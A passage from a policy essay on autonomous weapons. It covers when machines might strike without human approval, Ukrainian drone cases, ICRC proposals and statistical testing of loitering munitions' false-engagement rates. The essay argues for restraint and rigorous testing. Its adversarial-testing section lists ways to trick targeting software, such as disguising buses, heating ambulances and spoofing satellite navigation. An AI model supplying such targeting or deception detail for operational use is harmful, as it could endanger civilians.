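| A new target after a drone loses its link | Depends on the target | Depends on the target | Depends on the place | Yes | Rarely | Approval, unless the target has its own exception |
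| Civilian trucks in army use | No | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Approval |
| People | Does not apply | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Approval |

Defence against missiles and shells is the clearest exception, and armies have the most experience with it. According to the ICRC, many of the autonomous weapons in service are fixed in place. Very little in civilian life resembles a mortar shell in flight, so the main danger comes from where the defender's own rounds and the debris land.

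Aircraft are a bigger worry because an airliner can fly about as fast as some cruise missiles. The Patriot cases show what can happen when a long-range system has to tell aircraft from missiles. A gun that fires only at small objects skimming the sea a few kilometres from the ship carries far less risk of hitting an aircraft by mistake. The exception is also harder to justify for small drones, because many attack drones are shop-bought quadcopters with a grenade attached, and a journalist may be flying the same model. Automatic fire at slow quadcopters makes sense only where the defender has closed the airspace and can tell that people are obeying the closure.

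Vehicle protection systems detect a rocket or missile coming at a tank and shoot it down. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds, so no human can approve the shot in time. However, the interceptor may throw fragments around the vehicle. Read strictly, the tests would require the crew to switch the system off in a crowded street. Few armies would accept this, since the incoming rocket may kill bystanders as well as the crew. If a state wants to allow the system there, it should say so openly, acknowledge that bystanders may be present, and set a danger distance based on measurements.

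Radar-hunting munitions such as the Harpy identify radars well, but they cannot detect from a radar's signal whether civilians live nearby. An exception is plausible for air-defence radars on a bare ridge or a military airfield, but not for one that the enemy has parked among flats. The army would also have to explain why it could not locate the radar first and have a person select it as a target.

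Attacks on warships rarely need an exception, even though warships are easy to justify as targets. They are large and slow, so someone usually has minutes to select one, and a homing missile can then track and hit it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Attacks on submarines may need an exception because radio barely penetrates seawater, so a person may be unable to approve an attack by a weapon waiting on the seabed. A submarine crew that wants to surrender will normally surface, so limiting the weapon to submerged targets removes most of the risk of attacking a crew that is surrendering. The biggest remaining risk is hitting a neutral country's submarine, and a commander who cannot rule that out should use a torpedo that a crew steers through a wire.

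Armoured vehicles are the hardest case on land. Battlefields that look empty on a map often still have civilians in them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert who attributes 70% of soldiers' and civilians' injuries near Pokrovsk to small drones attacking along the highways. The figure comes from one unnamed medical facility, but it suggests that civilians were still using roads that armies were fighting over. An exception would need recent evidence that the specific area is empty of civilians, a short search, heavy jamming and no other weapon that could stop the tanks. An armoured breakthrough in a desert might meet these conditions, but merely having more drones than pilots would not be enough.

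### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

The most common use of machine guidance in Ukraine is semi-autonomous and needs no exception, because the drone's computer steers only the final approach to a target that a pilot has already marked.

Armies want this feature because jamming has become so effective. In 2024 a Ukrainian official put the hit rate of most small piloted drones at 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official predicted a rate of about 80% with AI. According to Trench Art, final guidance of this kind spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot credited it with a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The uncertainty about what was hit is a reminder that people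 may be choosing targets from a poor picture.

It is harder to decide what the drone may do if the link drops before anyone has selected a target. Jamming has then made approval impossible, but that satisfies only one of the tests. The drone could still come across a farm truck, a surrendering crew or a tank in a village. A fibre-optic cable may also make it possible to keep a person involved. Some drones trail one that carries video and the pilot's commands, and jamming does not affect it. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that these drones would become more common, and described the AI targeting the pilot's unit had tested as "raw" and poor at following moving vehicles. Cables limit a drone's range and can snag, so they will not suit every mission. But jamming alone never justifies a strike without approval, and a drone that has lost its link should normally fly home, land somewhere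 harmless or disable itself.

### What is known about unsupervised strikes

The best-documented case is a Russian drone that exploded in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times that it crashed into a wall while heading for a petrol station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises Ukrainian investigators' reasons for thinking that nobody was steering the drone. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted. Each is thought to have carried a small Nvidia computer. The one investigators examined was unencrypted and held pictures of the terrain, and its code showed what kinds of objects the drone would recognise and attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*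 (2026), these reportedly included propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

The evidence that the drone flew without a link is fairly strong, although it comes from one side in the war and the published photographs show the wreckage of two other drones. The evidence that it selected its own target is weaker, because operators had already chosen the petrol station and the drone may only have been choosing which part of it to hit. Some would call that semi-autonomous. The three people died because the drone failed to get round a building, which could also happen to a cruise missile. The human decision looks at least as bad as the machine's, because a petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object with civilians around it, and so the attack would have failed the tests whatever software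 the drone carried.

The attack near Bakhmut, in which ten drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, would be a purer example of autonomy, since the drones were instructed to destroy whatever they encountered. But the story comes from a drone manufacturer, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which describes a one-off test, adds "if true". A former defence minister cited by Meduza says Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. No deaths from these tests had been reported as of August. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets.

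Such weapons may exist, but how well they choose targets is unproven. The few strikes in Ukraine, mostly known from one party's account, are not enough to estimate an error rate, so an army that wants an exception would need other evidence of how often its weapon errs.

### Should the limit be military objectives by nature?

The ICRC wants a treaty to confine the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. It argues that these objects, besides having a more stable status, are usually easier to tell apart from civilian objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restore this limit, which had dropped out of their draft text.

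The category excludes some objects that are very stable military objectives by location or use, but this is a smaller military disadvantage than it seems. A bridge on an army's only supply route, for example, may remain a military objective for months, but because it doesn't move, a person can pick it out on a map and send a weapon to it. An army would want autonomous search mainly for objects that move, and among these, the vehicles that count as targets only because of their use change status fastest.

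A better objection is that requiring autonomous weapons to ignore vans rewards an enemy who moves troops in them. A sensible enemy will then use more vans, and civilians in vans will come under more suspicion. Approvers can still select a van when they see soldiers getting into it, but under heavy jamming some of those soldiers will get through, which is a real military disadvantage. The alternative is to let a weapon attack vans by their shape, when in most wars the great majority of vans have nothing to do with either army.

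### Should people be excluded?

Here the ICRC goes further and proposes to prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, mainly because a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds. The 2026 working paper adds that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them.

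Soldiers can stop being targets of a weapon that reacts to tanks by climbing out and walking away, because they then no longer match its target profile, though a blast nearby may still kill them. A weapon that reacts to human bodies gives them no comparable way out, because a soldier who drops a rifle and lies down still matches its target profile. This difference answers the objection that it is arbitrary to protect soldiers on foot from such weapons when a munition that destroys a tank usually kills the people inside.

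A harder case is a gun guarding a fenced and clearly marked strip of ground in front of a base. Civilians have good reason to stay out, and anyone crossing at night under fire is very likely to be an attacker. But it is hard to argue that human approval is impossible, because the gun is fixed and 200 metres from the soldiers it protects. They can run a cable to it and put a person at the other end, and add more people if they fear a mass assault.

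The ICRC also argues that the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in the 1990s worked well because states agreed to them before anyone had fielded the weapons. If the Bakhmut story is true, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before their first use against people, though perhaps not before their widespread use. That would make a ban harder to achieve, but it would not weaken the legal argument for one.

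Excluding attacks on people from the exceptions changes little for a state that adopts the tests. Such attacks fail the test of stability of status in almost any fighting, and commanders could still order them with human approval. The case for writing the exclusion down anyway is that a commander under pressure can always describe a particular group of soldiers as an unusually clear target.

### What landmines show

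Landmines show the danger of a weapon with a crude target profile and no end date. An anti-personnel mine reacts to a footstep, whether it comes from a soldier, a farmer or a child, and it stays active after the reason for laying it has gone.

Suppose someone steps on 2% of the live mines in a field each month. After a year of war, about 78% of the mines (0.98 to the power of 12) are still live. If peace then comes, the army has no right to attack anyone those mines injure afterwards. A sensor that reacted only to adults would barely help. Making the mines switch themselves off after a week would prevent nearly all of the later injuries, provided the switch worked.

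States tried several kinds of limits on mines before most of them turned to a ban. In 1907 they agreed on rules for sea mines that explode on contact, and required some to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 protocol to the CCW restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 called for fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines could stay active. Most states still thought these limits insufficient for landmines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to a treaty banning them. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in victims, but acknowledges that some military powers have refused to give the weapons up.

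Supporters of a general ban on autonomous weapons can reasonably say that this history shows limits failing. But the 1997 treaty did not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts a more selective design. A weapon is exempt if, among other things, it releases fewer than ten submunitions, each of which can detect and attack a single target object and destroy and deactivate itself electronically. States have therefore been willing to permit weapons that pick their own targets when those targets are objects and the weapons stop working on schedule.

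A loitering munition with fuel for forty minutes cannot repeat the landmine disaster on the same scale. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle comes much closer, because it can still be waiting after the circumstances that justified leaving it there have changed. Anyone considering an exception for such a drone should treat it as a landmine.

### A missile launcher hidden in a city

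*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, is a set of fictional battles that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in June 2026 for governments to practise on. In one of them, a state called Alpha is losing aircraft to a mobile missile launcher and its radar. Alpha's enemy, Beta, is hiding the launcher and radar in Beta Prime, one of its most crowded cities. The radar transmits in short bursts that imitate civilian communications, and the launcher keeps moving between narrow streets. Workers, commercial vehicles and local transport are still in the area. If Alpha waits for a clearer identification, the launcher may move deeper into the city.

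The compendium describes using an autonomous weapon either to strike while the radar is transmitting or to catch the launcher as it moves. It leaves the legal conclusions to its users.

The launcher and radar are military objectives by nature and will remain so throughout a short search. But they are hard to recognise because Beta has made its signals look like those of rooftop antennas. A loose target profile would include civilian equipment, while a strict one might miss the radar.

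The risk to civilians is the deciding factor in this case. Alpha does not control the city and cannot clear the streets, and a warning precise enough to help residents would also prompt the launcher's crew to leave. The compendium lets users vary the conditions, but even its most favourable version has only "reduced" civilian movement near the target. Striking the launcher while it is moving would be worse, because it would be among other traffic.

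Approval also seems possible. Suppose a munition is three kilometres away when the radar starts transmitting, and flies at 50 metres a second. It will take a minute to arrive, and an operator can study the pictures during that time. If the radar transmits for only 30 seconds, it will be silent before the munition arrives, whether or not a person is involved. A weapon that follows only the signal would then lose the launcher, but an operator with a camera might still find it parked in an alley.

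Alpha also has less autonomous means. It could keep a piloted drone over the district, use a guided weapon once someone has found the launcher, or try to disable the system through its computers, an option that Persi Paoli and colleagues raise. It should therefore refuse the exception and allow a strike only with human approval. The approver might still have to say no, for instance if the launcher is next to an occupied block of flats.

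Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so Alpha keeps those duties even though Beta chose to hide among civilians. An exception would also be little help against a target that even trained analysts are struggling to identify. Alpha's pilots would still have grounds to complain, because refusing an exception lets Beta benefit from hiding among civilians while Alpha's ground troops go without air support.

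Another scenario in the compendium could justify a limited exception. A formation of fast drones, with nobody aboard, is flying low towards one of Alpha's airbases. Alpha's radar may detect them late, so operators may not have time to approve each shot. Where the drones cross thinly populated country, Alpha could reasonably let its defences fire automatically under supervision, once its own aircraft are clear and provided that the operators can stop the firing if the radar starts showing false tracks. Over towns, where debris would fall on people, Alpha should leave the decision to fire with an operator and accept that some drones may reach the base.

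## Testing a weapon before it fires without approval

Suppose tanks have broken through in a desert, and an army wants to release the loitering munition against them without approving each target. Jamming is heavy, no other weapon can stop the tanks, and the army believes the area is empty of civilians, so the use might qualify as an exception. But a family may be driving out late, or an ambulance may come for the wounded, so the army still needs to know how often the munition would attack something other than a tank.

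### The order of work

Testers first specify the conditions in which they will measure the weapon's performance: terrain, weather, targets, traffic and enemy countermeasures. For the desert, they might specify flat gravel, daylight, clear air, two models of enemy tank, and netting as the only countermeasure. The army would then have no evidence about how the weapon behaves at night or in a village, and so no basis for letting it fire without approval there.

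Before any trial, engineers should also work out how the weapon and its operators could cause harm together. They can use system-theoretic process analysis to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that applied this method to a pilotless aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a human. These findings led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures.

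Before running any tests, the testers define what counts as a false engagement, build the test set and fix the pass mark, which is the highest rate of false engagements they will accept. They then run simulations, field trials and adversarial trials, in which a team tries to trick the weapon. If they chose the pass mark after seeing the results, they could always pick one that the weapon had met.

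Testers should fix the munition's score threshold in advance for the same reason. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that shops could use to spot under-age customers. They set its threshold after the test, at the lowest level that caught every minor, and acknowledged that this can make software look more reliable than it is. But they also required the software to make no mistakes about minors before they considered how many adults it stopped needlessly, and that order of priorities suits a weapon. Testers can first require the munition to spare protected people and objects, and then report how many tanks it still attacks.

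A named senior official should choose the pass mark, because it determines how many mistakes the army accepts. If the army plans 500 flights and expects the munition to encounter two protected vehicles or people on each, a rate of one false engagement per 1,000 encounters would mean one false engagement on average across all the flights. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programmes to document their risk tolerance before deployment.

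### Scoring a false engagement

Most strikes on unlawful targets are plainly false engagements, but testers need to decide in advance how to score the awkward cases.

| What the munition does in a trial | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Dives at a farm truck but misses, or breaks off because an operator stops it | False engagement, because in combat its aim may be better and the link may be down |
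| Dives at a tank whose crew is standing beside it with raised hands | False engagement, because the strike would kill people who are out of the fight |
| Dives at a burnt-out tank in an empty field | False engagement, but in a category of its own because it usually harms nobody |
| Dives at a working enemy tank with civilians beside it | Not a false engagement, but a separate count of strikes that could be disproportionate |
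| Follows a bus for a minute and then leaves it | Near miss, for engineers to investigate |

Testers also need to count encounters, which are the denominator of the rate. An encounter happens when a protected person or object comes into the sensor's view at a distance from which the munition could attack. A truck that stays in view for 300 video frames is one encounter. If testers counted frames, ten such trucks would count as 3,000 trials instead of 10.

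The rate of false engagements per encounter does not depend on how many tanks are around. The share of strikes that are wrong, which was 33% in the earlier valley example, changes whenever the traffic does. A commander can estimate the number of false engagements in a particular place by multiplying the rate per encounter by the number of encounters expected there, provided that the conditions are within those tested.

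### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose testers show the munition 5,000 tanks, 4,900 trucks and 100 ambulances. It classifies them all correctly except 40 ambulances, which it attacks. Its overall accuracy is 99.6%, even though it attacks 40% of the ambulances.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for programmes to report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the percentage of correct classifications. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that the software flagged. All three could be high for the munition that attacks ambulances. But the manual also calls for measures tailored to each mission, so a programme can add a rate for each protected class.

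Some designers treat an average as a pass mark. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a simulated test for an autonomous weapon and assumes that deployment requires at least 88% overall accuracy. On the test set above, a munition could reach 88% while attacking all 100 ambulances and 1,100 trucks.

A high rate of mission success can mislead in the same way. *REBAR* (2026) generated 215 simulated settings to test a military software agent. The agent recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it failed to reason about how its actions would affect bystanders.

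Testers therefore need a separate rate for each kind of protected person and object, broken down by the conditions that might change it. The munition may spare ambulances in clear air but attack them in dust, after a stone has cracked its lens, or when the enemy has draped them in camouflage netting. Six protected classes, four kinds of weather, three of terrain, three states of sensor damage and three kinds of deception make 648 combinations. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may meet could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations.

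No army can test all 648 combinations, but it can narrow the conditions in which it wants to use the weapon. If the munition may fly only in clear weather and must abandon its mission when it detects sensor damage, the army has to test only 54 combinations, plus whether the munition detects the damage. An army with little money for testing can still get an exception that covers fewer conditions.

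### How many clean trials are enough

Let *p* be the munition's true rate of false engagements per encounter with an ambulance. The chance that it spares one ambulance is 1 − *p*. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it spares *n* ambulances in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen *n* clean trials can then ask how high *p* could be before such a clean run became implausible. By convention, they draw the line where the run would happen only 5% of the time:

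(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a weapon completes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that seeing no cases does not prove a treatment harmless. Researchers can apply the rule to subgroups separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender, and weapon testers should do the same for ambulances, buses and surrendering soldiers.

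Testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 14,700 to show that it is below the 1 in 4,900 required for the valley described earlier. With 300 clean trials, they can show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

The munition has to be much better than the pass mark to have a good chance of passing. With a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, it would complete 3,000 trials without failing only 37% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 30,000.

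A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. Testers can allow for a few failures by planning a longer test:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,800 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 3,000 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,700. A munition whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 now has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and the chance keeps growing if they extend the test after every failure. If engineers change the software to fix the failure, testers should restart the count, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

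### Related trials and unrealistic simulations

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers get their 3,000 encounters by flying over 30 trucks 100 times each. Passes over the same truck in the same light tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of passes per truck and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. Even if *ρ* is 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 92. If every pass over a given truck has the same result, the testers have 30 independent trials and can rule out only rates above about 10%.

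Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled software whose failures may come in bursts, as when a self-driving car meets conditions that cause one mistake after another. They calculated the least confidence in the software's reliability a cautious assessor could justify. For software that nobody expects to be perfect, that confidence rises at first as it completes more trials without failure, but eventually falls if the assessor suspects at all that the trials are related. An extremely long record without failures may mean that the test cases are too easy or that the scorers are missing failures.

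Testers can guard against both problems with fairly little effort. They can include scenes that fooled earlier versions of the software and add a few faked false engagements to the records to see whether the scorers notice. They also need a main test set in which each kind of case appears about as often as it will in use, as Salako and Zhao advise. A separate set of hard cases is useful for finding faults, but mixing it with the main set would produce a rate that doesn't apply to any real use.

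Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but the upper bound on the error rate then applies only to the simulated world. If the munition attacks none of 100,000 simulated ambulances, the bound is about 1 in 33,000. But if 5% of real encounters involve a kind of haze that the simulator cannot reproduce, and the munition attacks 1 in 50 ambulances in that haze, its real error rate is at least 1 in 1,000, and another million simulations would not reveal this.

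The Pentagon's testers have trouble keeping simulations up to date. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that rival powers develop weapons faster than the United States builds validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

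### Field trials and adversarial trials

For field trials, testers can mount the munition's camera and computer, without a warhead, on an ordinary aircraft and fly it over real moving trucks and ambulances and actors playing surrendering soldiers. At one encounter every ten minutes, 3,000 encounters would take 500 hours of flying, so most trials will have to be simulated. Testers should recreate a sample of the field scenes in the simulator and compare how the munition reacts. If it starts to dive at a dusty ambulance in the desert but ignores the simulated copy, the simulated trials are not evidence of how it treats dusty ambulances. Testers should also try the complete weapon in the field because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes, technical scores may not match performance in operations.

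Semi-autonomous use can supply more field trials at little extra cost. While operators approve or reject targets, the software can record what it would have attacked on its own. These encounters involve the real enemy, real weather and real civilians. But operators make mistakes too, so someone has to check a sample of their decisions against later evidence. The log must also include the protected vehicles that the munition ignored, or nobody can calculate how often it would attack such vehicles. This partly answers the objection that an army at war cannot wait for years of testing, because the army can use the weapon with approval while gathering the evidence.

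In adversarial trials, a team plays the enemy and tries to make the munition attack the wrong thing or miss the right one. The team might fit a bus with a false gun barrel, put a heater under an ambulance's bonnet, or feed the munition false satellite positions so that it searches the next valley. An enemy has a motive to do these things, because a strike on a bus is useful propaganda. The team should have a copy of the weapon to take apart, because real enemies collect wreckage. Ukrainian investigators found out what the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would attack by reading the unencrypted data on its computer.

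The Department of Defense manual requires such tests to include evasion (deceiving the software) and data poisoning (tampering with its training or test data). The 3/*n* rule does not apply to the results because the team deliberately looks for the worst cases. One easy trick that works every time matters more than a thousand that fail. When the team finds nothing, testers should report how many people tried, for how long, and how much they knew about the weapon.

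### The stop command, lost links and groups

If an exception relies on supervision, testers have to find out how late a mistake can appear and still leave the operator time to stop the attack. Suppose an operator needs four seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, the signal takes one second, and the munition needs four more to pull out of its dive. At 50 metres a second, the operator cannot stop the attack if the mistake appears when the munition is less than 450 metres from the ambulance. Testers should measure these times with ordinary operators who do not know when the mistake will come, and with several dives happening at once. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so 300 successful stops in a row show only that fewer than about 1% fail.

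Testers should also cut the radio link in turn while the munition is searching, tracking and diving, and check each time that it does what its designers intended. They should test partial failures just as carefully, such as when the munition still sends video but receives no commands, or when an old command arrives after the link comes back. They should jam satellite navigation to see whether the munition leaves its search area, and let the time limit run out to see whether it disables itself.

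Several munitions used together can fail in ways that a single one cannot. If ten of them share their detections, one wrong label can send all ten at the same ambulance. If two choose the same tank, the second may arrive while the wounded crew is climbing out. Tests therefore have to use as many munitions as the army wants permission to release together. That may be difficult in the United States, where the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants ranges to invest in sites that can safely host several unmanned systems at once, with enough radio spectrum to operate them and enough instruments to record what happens.

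### Testing again after an update

Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook, requires testers to check after any change that critical safety features still work as well as before. Each new or revised operating state, such as a new search mode, needs its own testing, as the head of DOT&E directs. A change to the rules for switching between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing.

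Retraining the software on new pictures can change its behaviour even if nobody edits the code. The Department of Defense manual notes that the same training data can produce different models on different training runs. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit another computer. The 3,000 clean trials done before retraining therefore tested a different weapon. Testers can rerun the simulations overnight, but they also need some new field trials.

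Reusing one test set for every update also lets developers see which scenes the software failed and adjust it until it passes them, without necessarily making it better at anything else. The manual requires a separate test set that testers never share with developers and that includes situations unlike those in the training data. Testers should add to that set over time, because even a pass or fail result reveals a little about its contents.

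The Directive also calls for software that engineers can quickly reprogram with new data, which makes sense against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage. But each update undermines the evidence for the exception. Until new tests are complete, the army can either require human approval to fire the updated munition or go back to the tested version, if that version still works.

A munition that goes on learning in flight would need retesting each time it learned something. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems "almost certainly cannot be subjected to the necessary test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Wood, the philosopher who argued that the law binds soldiers and not their equipment, is otherwise sympathetic to autonomous weapons. An army should not grant an exception to a weapon that learns in flight.

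### Official guidance

Besides the Directive and the manual, the US Department of Defense has published detailed guidance for people who test weapons during development, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a companion guidebook on autonomous systems. These documents support most of the steps above, including realistic trials, secret test data, adversarial testing and monitoring after a weapon enters service. But the guidebook on autonomous systems describes itself as guidance, not a directive, and the manual leaves each programme to define the performance its software must reach.

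The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The vision-language models that can infer some context from a picture are generative. The Pentagon's operational testers therefore have the least guidance for the software most likely to weaken the case for human approval.

Allied guidance is more general. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, states should test military AI rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Declaration gives allies these shared aims but does not set a common standard for passing tests. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, including Britain,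 France, Japan and Australia, but not Russia, China, India or Iran. Australia's defence force has also published policy settings for its own use of AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

### Staff and money for testing

Guidance is of little use without people to apply it. DOT&E oversees and judges the tests that the American military services run. By the end of January 2025, it had warned in its annual report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and other new technologies (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*).

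In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported a promised saving of $300 million a year. The office had received about $350 million for the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. Its main outside research institute was told to stop all work for the office, CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported.

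Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in June 2026.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellations, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise, and that the loss of knowledge made undocumented faults more likely to reach soldiers. The halt to contract work disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They also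 worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests.

The services' own testers still test American weapons, but these cuts weaken the independent check on whether those tests are good enough. An exception depends heavily on that check, because the service that wants the weapon also has an interest in seeing it pass. DOT&E was reviewing its workload in June 2026, and it says that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software and data analysis.

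### An enemy who adapts

Even a perfect set of 3,000 trials supports a prediction only if future encounters resemble the tested ones, and an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose the munition attacks 1 ambulance in 1,000 in the trials. The enemy then finds a paint pattern that makes it attack an ambulance every time, and paints captured ambulances so that 1 in 50 of those the munition encounters has the pattern. The munition now attacks about 1 ambulance in 50, although its software has not changed. No number of earlier trials could have ruled this out, because nobody had thought to test the pattern.

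The Department of Defense guidebook says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the failures with the worst consequences are very rare. It also warns that a test's assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. Testing cannot show that a particular desert will be empty on the day the weapon is used, or that a commander will keep the munition within the tested conditions.

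Testers should put human operators through the same scenes as the munition, because supporters of autonomous weapons could reasonably object that no army tests a soldier on 3,000 ambulances before issuing a rifle. If the operators attack more ambulances than the munition does, that counts in the munition's favour. But unlike soldiers, who make different mistakes, every copy of the munition has the same flaw, so an enemy who discovers it can exploit it against all of them on the same day.

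### When to stop

The army may still be able to use a weapon that fails these tests, but with human approval. It should drop the exception if the weapon misses the pass mark for any protected class, however well it does on the others. It should also drop the exception if the adversarial team can repeatedly trigger false engagements with cheap materials, or if the field trials go clearly worse than the simulations predicted. In each case, engineers can try again with a new version and a new count.

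Some faults are serious enough to stop the whole programme until engineers have fixed them, because an operator's approval would not protect anyone from them. Examples include a munition failing to respond to the stop command, leaving its search area, or switching to another vehicle after an operator has approved a target. A false engagement that nobody can explain should also stop the programme, because engineers cannot show that they have fixed a fault without knowing its cause.

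The army should also suspend an exception if it no longer has the staff to retest the weapon, because the enemy and the software will both keep changing. The original test results may no longer apply to either within a few months.

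## Limiting targets, area, time and number of strikes

A commander has to keep the munition within the conditions it was tested in, and limits on its use do this. They also let the commander supply some of the missing context in advance. The munition over the desert cannot tell whether a vehicle is carrying a family, but a commander who has closed the only road can make it unlikely that a family will be there. Boulanin and colleagues found no single set of limits that suits every situation, and concluded that armies will need to combine several kinds. This makes sense because each kind fails in a different way.

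### Targets, boundaries, time and number

Limiting the types of target lets people make the legal classification before launch. If the munition may attack only two models of enemy tank, nearly everything that matches will be military by nature. The limit fails if friendly troops drive the same model, if a farm vehicle fits the profile, or if the crew has surrendered. Programmers can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but it won't include the new location of a field hospital that moved recently.

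A boundary lets the commander use what people know about a place, such as where the villages are. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the draft text before the CCW's expert group also calls for a defined perimeter. The boundary has to lie well inside the area that people have examined. If the munition's position can be wrong by 200 metres, its fragments fly 150 metres, and a tank can drive 400 metres during the dive, the margin should be at least 750 metres. False satellite signals could send the munition much further off course than that, so it needs a second way to navigate and should hold fire when the two positions conflict.

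A time limit stops the munition from acting on an outdated forecast. The ICRC points out that changes on the ground become larger and more likely as the area and duration grow. But if the crew programs the limit as "forty minutes" and the launch slips by an hour, the munition will search at a time nobody assessed. Setting the limit as a fixed time of day, such as 14:40, is safer.

A maximum number of strikes makes people reassess the situation before allowing more. After three hits, for example, the surviving tanks may be retreating, and destroying a fourth may gain little. The maximum also limits the harm when the software keeps making the same mistake, though it can't prevent a wrong first strike. For loitering munitions, the limit has to be on how many the army releases, because a limit on each weapon would still let ten munitions make ten strikes.

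### Excluding civilians and supervising the weapon

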